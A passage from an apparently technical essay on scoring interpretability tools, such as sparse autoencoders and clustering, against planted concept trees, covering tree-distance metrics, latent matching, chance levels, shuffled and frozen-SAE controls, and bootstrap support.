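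Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to carry out the same programs in components chosen beforehand, using a method that swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a program counts the letters in a word and reports whether there are more than three, and the researchers assign the count to one component. They run the network on "cat" but replace that component's activation with the one it has for "horse". If the component holds the count, the output should change from no to yes, just as the program's output would if its count were swapped. Training penalises the network when its output differs from the program's.

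An earlier version of this method swapped only the assigned components, so other components could still perform part of the computation. The stricter version also swaps the activations of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. Training continued until the network passed both kinds of check on all the validation data. This largely removes the risk that the network has failed to learn the planted circuit, because the researchers use only networks that demonstrably implement it.

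In a comparison of circuit-finding tools on networks with planted circuits, ACDC, an automatic search method, clearly outperformed a version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had given a much less clear result. Testing against a planted answer can therefore show which tool is better when hand-worked examples do not.

The comparison used 16 networks based on Tracr programs. The benchmark has since grown to 85 such networks, 59 of them based on programs from another collection, TracrBench. It also includes one network with a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because each network performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition.

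The same training method could plant a concept tree. An experimenter could assign "dog" and "cat" to chosen directions and train the network until swapping one for the other changed every property that poodles inherit from dogs, but none that they inherit from animals. The network would then certainly use the tree, but the experimenter would again have decided how the network represents it, as with artificial activations. If the experimenter instead plants the tree only in the data, as Sobotka and colleagues did, training determines the representation, but the experimenter has to check whether the network learned the tree at all.

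## Measuring the distance between the recovered and the planted tree

Biologists have several scores for how far a recovered tree is from the true one, and two scores can rank the same recovered trees differently. Most compare only how the leaves group together. That suits clustering methods, but it omits the latents that an SAE places above the leaves.

### Counting shared splits

The most widely used score is the Robinson-Foulds (RF) distance, which Robinson and Foulds published in 1981:

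RF = (splits only in the planted tree) + (splits only in the recovered tree)

A tool might recover the unrooted eight-leaf tree of animals and plants with the beagle (B) and the Siamese (C) swapped. If we name each split by the leaves on one side, the planted tree has the splits AB, CD, EF, GH and ABCD, and the recovered tree has AC, BD, EF, GH and ABCD. The recovered tree is missing two planted splits (AB and CD) and has two false ones (AC and BD), so the RF distance is 4.

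An unrooted tree with n leaves has at most n − 3 informative splits, so the largest possible distance is 2(n − 3), which is 10 here. *Accuracy of phylogeny reconstruction methods combining overlapping gene data sets* divides by this maximum and treats the result, here 0.4, as the proportion of false or missing splits. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011), in *On the accuracy of language trees*, divide by the number of splits the two trees actually have. The two versions agree when both trees are binary but can differ widely when one is not. For rooted trees, the distance counts clades instead of splits, and the exchange scores 4 out of a maximum of 12.

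RF's main weakness is that it counts an almost correct split as completely wrong. In a comb-shaped tree with leaves A to H, A pairs with B, C joins that pair, D joins those three, and so on. The splits are AB, ABC, ABCD, ABCDE and ABCDEF. If A moves to the far end, next to H, the splits become BC, BCD, BCDE, BCDEF and BCDEFG. The two trees share no splits, so the RF distance is 10 out of a possible 10, even though the trees are identical once A is removed.

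Moving a leaf breaks every split between its old and new positions. The percolation trees of Brill and Carlson have hundreds of merges above an average point, so one misplaced point could break hundreds of splits.

RF also doesn't account for how much of the tree has moved. In *Information theoretic Generalized Robinson-Foulds metrics for comparing phylogenetic trees*, Smith compared moving one leaf with moving two leaves to the same place. RF gave both changes the same score in all 289 cases. In a concept tree, misplacing the poodle can therefore get the same score as misplacing all dogs.

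### Quartets, paths and partial credit

The quartet distance is the share of four-leaf sets that the two trees pair up differently. An unrooted binary tree pairs up any four leaves in one of three ways, such as AB against CD. Eight leaves give 70 such sets. Moving A in the comb changes the pairing in all 35 sets that contain A and in no others, so the distance is 0.5. Exchanging the beagle and the Siamese changes the pairing in 17 sets, which are the set of all four animals and the 16 sets that combine three animals with one plant.

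A tool scores well on the quartet distance if it places most leaves roughly right. According to Pompei and colleagues, when two subtrees trade places, RF counts the branches on the path between them, regardless of the subtrees' size, while the quartet distance grows with the number of leaves in the subtrees. RF is therefore better for measuring how far something has moved, and the quartet distance for measuring how many leaves have moved.

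A path-length distance instead compares how far apart the leaves are. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017), in *Found in Translation*, chose one because of RF's weakness with single leaves. They were reconstructing a tree of 17 European languages from the traces that each language leaves in translations into English and French. For each pair of leaves, they counted the branches between them in both trees, squared the difference, and added up the squares:

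distance = Σ (path in recovered tree − path in planted tree)²

A second version replaces the number of branches with their total length, which would be useful if a planted tree had meaningful branch lengths.

A tree can do well on this score by having the right overall proportions, even if some of its groups are wrong. When Smith compared random trees with eight leaves, their shapes alone explained 48% of the variation in a closely related path distance, but almost none of the variation in the quartet distance. A tool that tends to return balanced trees could therefore do well on a balanced planted tree even if it recovered little about how the concepts are related. The largest possible value is also hard to calculate, so a raw score of 100 is hard to interpret.

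Generalised RF distances keep the idea of comparing groups but give partial credit. Böcker, Canzar and Klau (2013), in *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric*, pair each clade of one tree with at most one clade of the other. A pair Y and Y′ costs

2 − 2 × (number of leaves in both / number of leaves in either)ᵏ

and a clade without a partner costs 1. Identical clades cost nothing. A large k makes the score behave like ordinary RF, while k = 1 gives the most credit for near misses. In the rooted comb, for example, the planted clade ABC pairs with BC, and they share two of three leaves, so at k = 1 the pair costs 0.67. Ordinary RF would charge 2 for the same two clades.

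The pairing must also preserve nesting, so if one clade lies inside another in the first tree, its partner must lie inside the other's partner. This rule prevents absurd pairings, but Böcker and colleagues proved that it makes the best pairing NP-hard to find, so an exact calculation may be impractical for large trees. Smith left out the rule to save time when testing this score.

The table gives the scores for both examples. The last row uses rooted trees, for which ordinary RF would be 4 and 12 out of 12.

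| Score | Beagle and Siamese exchanged | A moved along the comb |
|---|---|---|
| RF | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Quartet distance | 17 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Path-length distance, each pair counted once | 16 | 100 |
| Generalised RF with k = 1 | 2.7 of 12 | 4.2 of 12 |

Smith's own version measures the overlap between two splits in bits, as the amount by which knowing a leaf's side of one split reduces uncertainty about its side of the other. For the even split ABCD against EFGH, a leaf is equally likely to be on either side, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the leaf's side of the split BCD against AEFGH removes 0.55 of that bit. The clustering information distance is the most information the two trees could share minus the total overlap under the best pairing of their splits.

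Smith tested this score against RF, the quartet distance and many others, and recommends it as the best of those that match splits. It ranked moves of different lengths almost perfectly, and it always gave a larger distance when two leaves moved instead of one. An older generalised RF distance was better at sorting trees into clusters by origin. Smith designed both the score and the list of tests, so the recommendation calls for some caution. Plain RF was among the weaker scores in most of the tests, so the case against it does not depend on which replacement is best.

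The choice of score can change how good a method looks on real data. In *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning*, Kuang, Qiu and Kim (2025) worked with 102 cells of the worm *C. elegans*, whose cell divisions biologists have recorded completely. A tree built directly from the cells' gene activity had a normalised RF of 0.92 and a quartet distance of 0.55. They then trained networks on part of the known tree to produce better distances between cells. One standard training method reduced RF by only 18% but the quartet distance by 64%, probably because it put most cells in the right region of the tree without getting many exact groups.

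The unrooted scores cannot detect a misplaced root. If the root of the eight-leaf tree moves to the branch that leads to the poodle, RF and the quartet distance are both 0. The triplet distance, the rooted counterpart of the quartet distance, compares which two leaves are closest in each set of three. *Algorithms for Computing the Triplet Quartet Distances for Binary General Trees* notes that three is the smallest number of leaves on which two rooted trees can differ. The misplaced root changes 22 of the 56 triplets, so triplets suit concept hierarchies better than quartets whenever the tool returns a root.

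### Nodes with more than two children

Every parent in *SynthSAEBench*'s trees has four children, while neighbour joining and average linkage return binary trees. A standard RF score would count this difference as a large error even if the clustering were perfect.

One planted tree has 64 leaves, with 4 nodes and then 16 nodes between the root and the leaves, so it has 20 clades below the root. A binary tree with 64 leaves has 62. At best, a binary method returns all 20 planted clades and 42 others that divide the tree further. The RF distance is then 42, or 0.51 when divided by the 82 clades in the two trees, which makes the recovered tree look half wrong. Generalised RF does not help, because each of the 42 additional clades has no planted clade left to match and adds 1 to the distance.

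A tool that finds no groups and attaches all 64 leaves directly to the root misses 20 clades and adds none. Its RF is 20, which is better than 42. If the experimenter divides by 124, the maximum for binary trees, the empty tree still scores better, at 0.16 against 0.34. Dividing by the total number of clades in the two trees reverses the order, because the empty tree then scores 1, the worst possible score.

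The quartet distance gives more sensible results here. The planted tree leaves about 19% of the four-leaf sets unresolved, meaning it does not split the four leaves into two pairs. The perfect binary tree differs from the planted tree only on these sets, so its distance is 0.19. The empty tree resolves no sets, so it differs on all the others and its distance is 0.81. *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees* (Bansal, Dong and Fernández-Baca, 2009) adds an adjustable weight for sets that only one tree resolves. With a weight of 0.5, the perfect binary tree's distance would be 0.09.

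Researchers who study language trees met the same problem. Pompei and colleagues compared binary trees built from word lists with the Ethnologue, an expert catalogue of the world's languages that often puts many languages under one node. To avoid counting finer detail as an error, they changed both scores:

- generalised RF score = share of the recovered tree's splits that contradict the reference
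- generalised quartet score = (four-leaf sets that the trees pair up differently) / (sets that the reference resolves)

A split contradicts the reference if no tree could contain both that split and all the splits in the reference. A split that only divides a large group further is not an error, so the perfect binary tree above would score 0 on both measures. With one of the two word distances, neighbour-joining trees contradicted the Ethnologue in 12% to 32% of their splits, depending on the continent, when averaged over each continent's language families.

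These scores suited that study because every recovered tree was binary. They would be unreliable for tools that can leave groups unresolved, because neither score penalises a missing group. A tool that returned only one correct split would get a perfect 0 on both.

The reason for forgiving finer detail is also weaker for planted trees. According to Pompei and colleagues, the Ethnologue leaves some groups unresolved because it lacks information, so a finer division might be right. When a node in a planted tree has four children, the experimenters know that the four are equally related, so a tool that groups two of them together has reported a group that does not exist. This is a mistake if the tool could have returned all four separately, but a limitation of the output format if it can only return binary trees.

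Draganov and Skiena (2024), in *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, had the same mismatch when they built trees of up to 81 Indo-European languages from the shapes of their word embeddings, tables that give each word a position in space. They used six tree distances and judged each against copies of the same tree with shuffled leaves. In a second experiment, they kept the branching of the Ethnologue tree fixed and used their distances only to decide which language went on which leaf. This removes the mismatch but gives the tool the correct shape in advance, so it could only be an additional check on a concept tree.

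A simpler solution is to report different kinds of error separately. The evolutionary study *Spectral cluster supertree* counts clades as true positives, false positives and false negatives. These counts give precision, the share of recovered clades that are in the planted tree, and recall, the share of planted clades that the tool recovered. The perfect binary tree has a recall of 1 and a precision of 20/62 = 0.32. Combining the two into F1 adds no information beyond RF, because F1 equals 1 minus the RF distance divided by the total number of clades in the two trees.

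Precision counts both harmless detail and real contradictions as false positives, so the two need to be separated. *Scoutknife*, a method that tends to leave conflicting branches unresolved, used a similar approach, avoiding RF and reporting both the nodes that agree and the nodes that do not conflict. For concept trees, we could report three counts: planted clades that are missing, recovered clades that contradict the planted tree, and recovered clades that only divide a planted group further. These counts are 0, 0 and 42 for the perfect binary tree, and 20, 0 and 0 for the empty tree.

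### Scoring the concepts above the leaves

None of the scores so far depends on which latent sits at an internal node. If a tool groups the leaves correctly but swaps the dog and cat latents above them, RF is still 0.

Tumour trees are closer to concept hierarchies than species trees are, because their internal nodes are labelled too. Each node is a population of cells, and its label lists the mutations that first appeared there. Guang, Smith-Erb and Oesper (2023), in *A weighted distance-based approach for deriving consensus tumor evolutionary trees*, describe two distances for such trees. The parent-child distance counts the parent-child pairs found in only one of the two trees. The ancestor-descendant distance also counts more distant pairs, such as grandparent and grandchild. Guang and colleagues prefer the second, partly because all of a population's descendants inherit its mutations,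 not just its children. The same reasoning applies to taxonomic hierarchies.

Researchers who have software arrange lists of terms into taxonomies use the same two comparisons as precision and recall. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018) defines them for "is-a" pairs:

precision = correct pairs / pairs in the recovered tree

recall = correct pairs / pairs in the planted tree

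The edge score uses only direct parent-child pairs, and the ancestor score uses all pairs in which one concept lies above the other. For the edge score, precision, recall and F1 are equal if both trees have the same number of edges.

The full eight-leaf hierarchy has 15 concepts, 14 edges and 34 ancestor pairs. Suppose a tool has no latents for the middle level (dog, cat, conifer and flower) and attaches the poodle, beagle, Siamese and Persian directly to "animal", and the four plants directly to "plant". Only two of its 10 edges, from "living thing" to "animal" and to "plant", are in the planted tree, so edge precision is 0.2, recall is 0.14 and F1 is 0.17. But all 18 of its ancestor pairs are correct, because they are also in the planted tree, where "animal" is still an ancestor of "poodle", for example. Ancestor precision is therefore 1, recall is 18/34 = 0.53 and F1 is 0.69.

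The next table compares this error with three others on the same tree.

| Error | Clade F1 | Edge F1 | Ancestor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole middle level is missing | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Beagle and Siamese are exchanged | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| The dog and cat latents are exchanged above correct groups | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| "Dog", with its two breeds, is under "plant" | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

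The edge score penalizes the missing level far more than any other error, although every concept the tool placed above another is in fact more general. It penalizes putting dogs under plants the least, because that breaks only one edge. The ancestor score counts that mistake three times, once for "dog" and once for each breed. In a larger tree, one wrong link near the top could misplace dozens of concepts and still break only one edge.

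In *SPARROW*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models arrange 1,000 categories from Google's product taxonomy. A baseline that chose each category's parent separately had an edge F1 of 0.588 and an ancestor F1 of 0.453. Their own method, which builds small taxonomies and merges them, had an edge F1 of 0.579 and an ancestor F1 of 0.745. The two methods chose direct parents about equally well, but the baseline's errors disrupted many more ancestor relations.

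Zhang and colleagues also describe how false edges arise when a middle concept is absent. If a small batch of terms contains "animal" and "poodle" but not "dog", the best available parent for "poodle" is "animal". That link is reasonable within the batch but wrong as a direct edge in the full taxonomy. An SAE without a latent for "dog" would have the same gap, so missing levels are likely to be a common error in tests of concept trees.

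The ancestor score can be too high if the experimenter has joined a forest under an artificial root. Every concept is then below that root, so all of the root's pairs are correct by construction. If "living thing" were such a root in the example with the missing level, 10 of the 18 correct pairs would come from the root. Without the root's pairs, the ancestor F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.57, and the edge F1 falls to 0. Edge and ancestor scores do not need a joined tree, so they can compare two forests directly. Features outside any planted tree can also stay in the test, because attaching one of them to a parent adds a false pair.

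### Matching latents to planted concepts

Before computing any of these scores for an SAE, an experimenter has to match its latents to planted concepts. Matching by the cosine between directions, as *SynthSAEBench* does, is risky when a child's latent has absorbed its parent's direction. If a latent points equally along "poodle" and "dog", the experimenter can't tell from its direction which concept it stands for, but can tell from the fact that it fires on poodles but not on other dogs. Matching by firings is probably safer for scoring trees, with the directions as a check.

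One workable procedure has four steps:

1. On data not used to train the SAE, compute the F1 between every latent's firings and every planted feature's.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and allow a latent or a feature to remain unpaired if its best available match is below a threshold.
3. Give each paired latent the name of its feature.
4. Keep the unpaired latents and features, and count them as extra and missing.

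The optimisation can include the threshold as a penalty for unpaired items, just as Böcker and colleagues penalise a clade without a partner. If pairing two items with similarity s adds a penalty of 1 − s, and each unpaired item adds 0.15, then pairing them lowers the total penalty only when s is above 0.7. But Böcker and colleagues' nesting rule does not belong here, because it would let a latent's position in the recovered tree influence its name.

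A one-to-one pairing treats duplicates and mergers as errors. If two latents each fire on half of all dogs, at most one can be matched to "dog", and the other counts as an extra. If one latent fires on both poodles and beagles, it can be matched to only one of those concepts, and the other counts as missing. Both problems also arise with tumour trees. When two mutations label the same node, Guang and colleagues count each as an ancestor of the other, which adds false pairs if the true tree separates them. *A multi-labeled tree dissimilarity measure for comparing "clonal trees" of tumor progression* argues that the distance should be 0 when two trees differ only in how finely they divide the mutations among nodes. *Triplet-based similarity score for fully multilabeled trees with poly-occurring labels* allows the same label to appear more than once.

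A merged latent fails to distinguish two planted concepts, but it does not put either in the wrong place in the tree. The clearest solution is to report the number of duplicates and mergers separately. The experimenter can then merge the duplicates and recompute the tree scores to see how much of the error came from duplicates.

Unpaired leaves cause a particular problem for RF. *The k-Robinson–Foulds Dissimilarity Measures for Comparison of Labeled Trees* (Khayatian, Valiente and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of two trees with the same shape and six edges each that differ only in the name of one node. Their RF distance is 12, the maximum, because every split divides the complete set of names and so includes the changed one. Comparing edges would find only one difference in each tree. An experimenter using RF, triplets or quartets therefore has to cut both trees back to the leaves they share.

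Removing unpaired features and latents before scoring makes a tool look better than it is, unless the report also states how much was removed. Suppose a tool finds only one of the four main branches of a *SynthSAEBench* tree: the root, one of its children, and the 4 nodes and 16 leaves below that child. If all 21 of its links are correct, every score is perfect once the experimenter drops the 63 features without a latent. Against the whole tree, edge recall is 21/84 = 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. If the tool also returned 79 links between latents that match no planted feature, its edge precision would be 21/100, but dropping those latents would raise it to 1.

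Taxonomy methods can achieve high precision while omitting many categories. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Chain-of-Layer had the highest ancestor precision of the four methods, 0.893, but included only 44% of the categories. Its ancestor recall was 0.246, and its F1 of 0.386 was the lowest. The 2018 paper on taxonomy induction reports a similar trade-off between a partial version of its method, which had higher precision, and a full version, which had much higher recall. Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*, require every given concept to appear exactly once and allow no others, so omitted and invented concepts both count as errors.

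That requirement is too strict for an SAE with fewer latents than planted features, such as the standard SAE of *SynthSAEBench*. An evaluation can fairly score such an SAE on how well it arranges the concepts it found, as long as it also reports the share of concepts found and the score against the full tree.

### Which scores to report together

Clustering methods do not name internal nodes, so the most useful measures for them are the three clade counts combined with the triplet distance, or with the quartet distance if the method returns an unrooted tree. The clade counts show which groups the method missed, contradicted or divided further. The triplet distance shows whether many broken clades come from one stray leaf or from widespread disorder. RF is also worth including if the report states how it was normalised, because readers know it and can compare it with results from biology.

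An evaluation of an SAE should first report coverage, meaning how many planted features have a latent, how many latents match nothing, and how many are duplicates or mergers. The main score should then be precision and recall on ancestor pairs, excluding any artificial root. This score measures whether concepts sit under the right ancestors, and it does not drop sharply when a level is missing. The evaluation should also report edge precision and recall. High ancestor precision with a low edge score points to missing levels, while low values on both point to misplaced concepts. If the same study also tests clustering methods, clade counts and triplet distance on the shared leaves allow a direct comparison, but they cannot show whether the latents above those leaves are correct.

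Many of these choices, especially the matching threshold and the treatment of unpaired latents, can change the ranking of tools. Experimenters should therefore make these choices before they see any recovered tree, and publish the recovered trees so that others can score them differently.

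## Chance level, control runs and support for single branches

A tree score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which is the score a tool would get with no information about the planted tree. The chance level depends on the scoring method, the shape of the planted tree and the trees the tool can return. Experimenters can also run controls, in which they remove some of the information and check whether the score falls.

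### The odds of guessing the planted tree

One can count binary trees by adding one leaf at a time. Three leaves form a single unrooted tree with three branches. A fourth leaf can attach to any of these branches, and each new leaf adds two branches, so the fifth leaf has five places to attach, the sixth has seven, and so on. Eight leaves therefore allow 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 = 10,395 unrooted trees. The root can go on any of the 13 branches of each tree, which gives 135,135 rooted trees.

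A method that merges all clusters in pairs can produce far fewer trees. It can pair eight leaves in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways and the four resulting pairs in three ways, which gives 315 balanced trees. If the planted tree is also balanced, a random choice among these has a 1 in 315 chance of being right.

Sobotka and colleagues recovered the planted taxonomy of eight invented entities exactly from OLMo 2 1B. Picking at random from the 315 balanced trees would give an exact match about 0.3% of the time, which is 429 times as often as picking from all rooted binary trees. The match for Pythia-160M was close but not exact. Seven of the balanced trees share at least four of the six clades with the planted tree, so a random pick would match that closely about 2% of the time.

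These odds apply to a single attempt. Sobotka and colleagues chose their layer on the basis of earlier research, but someone who clustered all 12 layers of Pythia-160M and reported the best tree would have up to 12 chances to match the planted tree by luck. If three independent runs all returned the planted tree, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in 31 million. Showing that all three of Sobotka and colleagues' runs did so would make their result much stronger.

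Clustering failed to recover the planted tree before the network was trained on it, which shows that the method and the spelling of the names are not enough to produce the tree. This control doesn't rule out a lucky match after training, because a method with no information would also fail it 314 times out of 315.

### How random trees score

Most random trees have a Robinson-Foulds (RF) distance from the planted tree that is close to the maximum. The table compares the planted eight-leaf tree with every unrooted binary tree on the same leaves, and separately with just the 315 balanced ones.

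| RF distance | All binary trees | Balanced trees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no split in common) | 7,088 (68%) | 176 (56%) |
| 8 | 2,708 (26%) | 100 (32%) |
| 6 | 512 (4.9%) | 32 (10%) |
| 4 | 76 (0.7%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| 2 | 10 (0.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| 0 | 1 (0.01%) | 1 (0.3%) |

A distance of 4 out of 10 is unlikely to arise by chance, since fewer than 1% of all binary trees do that well. Among balanced trees the share is 2.2%, so the same score is weaker evidence when it comes from a tool that can return only balanced trees.

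Bryant and Steel (2008), in *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric*, explain the crowding. Biologists call two leaves that form a group of their own a cherry. A random tree with n leaves contains a particular cherry with probability 1/(2n − 5), which is 1/11 for eight leaves. Larger groups are less likely to turn up by chance. The split between the four animals and the four plants appears in only 2% of random trees. In a large tree, almost all accidental matches are therefore cherries, and the number of shared splits approximately follows a Poisson distribution with

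mean = c / 2n

where c is the number of cherries in the planted tree.

In a balanced tree every leaf belongs to a cherry, so c = n/2 and the mean number of shared splits is 1/4. About 78% of random trees then share no split with the planted tree, and 97% share at most one, for trees of 100 or 1,000 leaves. A comb-shaped tree has only two cherries, so with 100 leaves about 99% of random trees share no split with it. *Combinatorics of k-Interval Cospeciation for Cophylogeny* (2014) concludes that RF is less useful for simulations with large random trees, because almost all of them are at the maximum distance.

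This makes it easy to beat chance on a large tree. If a tool recovers three of the 97 splits in a balanced tree with 100 leaves, its normalised RF is 0.97, which is very poor, yet a random tree would do that well only about 0.2% of the time. A tool can therefore perform "significantly better than chance" on RF while missing nearly every split.

The crowding also makes RF poor at comparing weak tools. In 1993, Steel and Penny compared the distributions of RF, quartet and path distances between random trees with 12 leaves, according to *Distributions of topological tree metrics*. RF can take only ten values between binary trees of that size. *Quartet Distance* cites their work when it states that this narrow range limits how well RF can distinguish trees, and it recommends RF mainly for very similar trees.

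The quartet distance has a lower chance level than the RF distance. There are three ways to pair four leaves, and a random binary tree pairs them correctly a third of the time, so the average distance is 0.67. A quartet distance of 0.6 is therefore close to guessing, while an RF distance of 0.6 on a large tree is much better than guessing. Anyone who reports both distances should print the chance level next to each.

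### Shuffling the labels

Random trees are a fair comparison only if the tool could have returned any of them. Shuffling the leaf labels avoids this problem because it keeps the shape of the recovered tree. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the recovered tree and the planted tree.
2. Reassign the names on the recovered tree's leaves at random and compute the distance again.
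3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Report the share of shuffled trees that come at least as close to the planted tree as the real one did.

Draganov and Skiena shuffled each of the language trees they built from word embeddings 100,000 times. With 144 trees and six distances, they ran 864 tests. In 484 of these, at least 95% of the shuffled trees were further from the reference than the real tree was. We would expect about 43 such results if the embeddings contained no information about language history. The tests are far from independent because they reuse the same embeddings, but the gap is much too large to ignore. In one test, the real tree was closer to the reference than all 100,000 shuffled copies.

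Even so, Draganov and Skiena describe their trees as not very precise. Shuffling tests whether the recovered tree has any relation to the reference, and a tree can pass with only one broad division correct.

The shape of the tree limits how strong the result can be. Eight leaves can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but in a balanced tree those orders produce only 315 different trees, so the share in step 4 can't fall below about 0.3%, however many shuffles the experimenter runs. A comb with eight leaves allows 20,160 different trees, so an exact match would be much stronger evidence.

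For SAEs, which name the concepts above the leaves too, it matters which names the experimenter shuffles. General concepts occur more often than specific ones, so a tool could put frequent latents above rare ones without knowing which concepts belong together. In the full eight-leaf hierarchy with its 15 concepts, suppose a tool gets the shape and the level of every concept right but assigns the names within each level at random. On average it would score

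| Names shuffled | Edge F1 | Ancestor F1 | Ancestor F1 without the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole tree, root included | 0.07 | 0.16 | – |
| Only within each level | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

This tool has no information about which animals are dogs, yet its ancestor F1 of 0.65 looks like partial success. If the chance level were set by shuffling names across the whole tree, the tool would appear to do far better than chance. Shuffling names only within levels, or among latents with similar firing rates, tests whether the tool has recovered anything beyond how general each concept is.

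### Random, shuffled and perfect SAEs

Experimenters can also damage the SAE itself. Chanin did this to test SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He took a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and made two broken versions. One has a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires on the same tokens as before but has another latent's direction. The other has random weights, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of latents active.

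He ran both through six tests. The two probing tests train a classifier to recognise a property of a text, such as its topic, from a few latents. In the description test, one language model describes what a latent fires on and another uses the description to predict when it fires. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier. RAVEL changes latents to alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

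| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three tests can't detect a shuffled decoder because they use only the firings. They do detect random weights, but the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 would look respectable if compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other three scores drop for both the shuffled decoder and the random weights. The evidence is weak for targeted probe perturbation, because the original SAE's score of 0.046 varied by 0.029 between repeated evaluations.

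Chanin built the opposite kind of control, a perfect SAE made from the true features of *SynthSAEBench*, and it scored below 11 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. When that test deleted 500 latents instead of the usual ten, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). Scores on targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting had almost no correlation with how closely the directions matched. Sparse probing scores correlated with it fairly well, although nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks.

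Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation thus detect a shuffled decoder but are unreliable measures of quality. Sparse probing is a more reliable measure but does not detect the shuffled decoder at all. (Chanin could not test RAVEL and the descriptions on artificial activations, because both need real language.) A new score for concept trees should therefore be tested with all three controls.

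The controls also need to suit the tool. Shuffling the decoder would ruin a tree built by clustering the decoder's directions, but it would not change a tree built from activation coverage, which depends only on which latents fire. A control for a coverage tree has to scramble the firings, for example by shifting each latent's record along the text by a different random distance. This keeps each latent's firing rate but destroys the overlaps between latents.

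### Good reconstruction without the features

Korznikov and colleagues show why reconstruction can't replace such controls. In the simpler of their two artificial data sets, all 3,200 features fired equally often. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the same data. A tree built from the BatchTopK SAE would have contained almost no correct concepts, and nobody could have told this from how well the SAE reconstructed the data.

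They then trained SAEs on real activations with some parts frozen at random values. In one version the decoder's directions never changed. In another, the soft-frozen version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

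| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is somewhat too strong, because they use whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. But the differences are often small, and the soft-frozen result is striking because, in a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature.

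Together, the two studies suggest that a high RAVEL score requires the encoder and decoder to fit each other but doesn't require the latents to be the model's own features. Shuffling a trained decoder cut the score to 0.29, while nearly random directions scored 0.73 when the encoder had trained alongside them.

A frozen SAE would also be a useful baseline for concept trees. Even a random latent responds similarly to poodles and beagles if their activations are similar, so a frozen encoder might yield a partly correct tree. Comparing its score with the trained SAE's would show how much of the tree comes from learning latents rather than from the activations themselves.

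### Data with no hierarchy

Some tools might report a hierarchy where none exists. To test for this, an experimenter can generate a second data set whose features have the same firing rates and strengths but no parents. In *SynthSAEBench* this would mean dropping the rules that link parents to children and drawing each feature at its observed rate in the original data. If the rates didn't match, a tool might behave differently only because the features had become more or less common.

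The benchmark's features outside the trees are poor controls because they are the rarest and the standard SAE is too small to learn them. The independent features used by Korznikov and colleagues also have no hierarchy, but their firing rates don't match those of any planted tree, and the study measured feature recovery, not links between features.

A coverage search run on the true firings of such data should return almost nothing, since even the most frequent feature covers only about 40% of an unrelated feature's firings. Rare features can still be covered by chance. If a feature fires only three times, there is a 6% chance that the most frequent feature covers all three firings. With 20 firings, the chance of reaching 90% coverage is about five in a million, so it makes sense to discard latents that rarely fire. Any links beyond these few chance ones would have to come from the SAE, for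 instance because one latent had merged several features.

Clustering always returns a tree, and so do SAEs with a built-in hierarchy. Counting links is pointless for these tools, since a gated child never fires without its parent, whatever the data contain. Instead, we can run the tool on data without a hierarchy and check for signs that the tree is meaningless. A built-in tree should reconstruct such data worse than a plain SAE does, and repeated runs should return different trees. If the built-in tree reconstructs the data at least as well and the runs agree, then neither reconstruction nor agreement between runs is evidence of a hierarchy on real data.

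A control with independent features is easy to pass. A harder control would include features that often fire together without either implying the other, as "doctor" and "hospital" might. A tool fails this control if it makes one feature in such a pair the parent of the other, because the two are associated but not hierarchically related.

For a trained network, the nearest equivalent is to cluster the activations of models like those that Sobotka and colleagues trained without shared properties.

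### Support for single branches

The controls so far judge a whole tree, but some of its branches may rest on much better evidence than others. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, proposed measuring this with the bootstrap, a general statistical method for estimating how much a result would vary with new data. It works as follows:

1. Keep all the species and draw characters at random from the data until there are as many as in the original. Each draw is from the full set, so some characters appear several times and others not at all.
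2. Build a tree from the new data set.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
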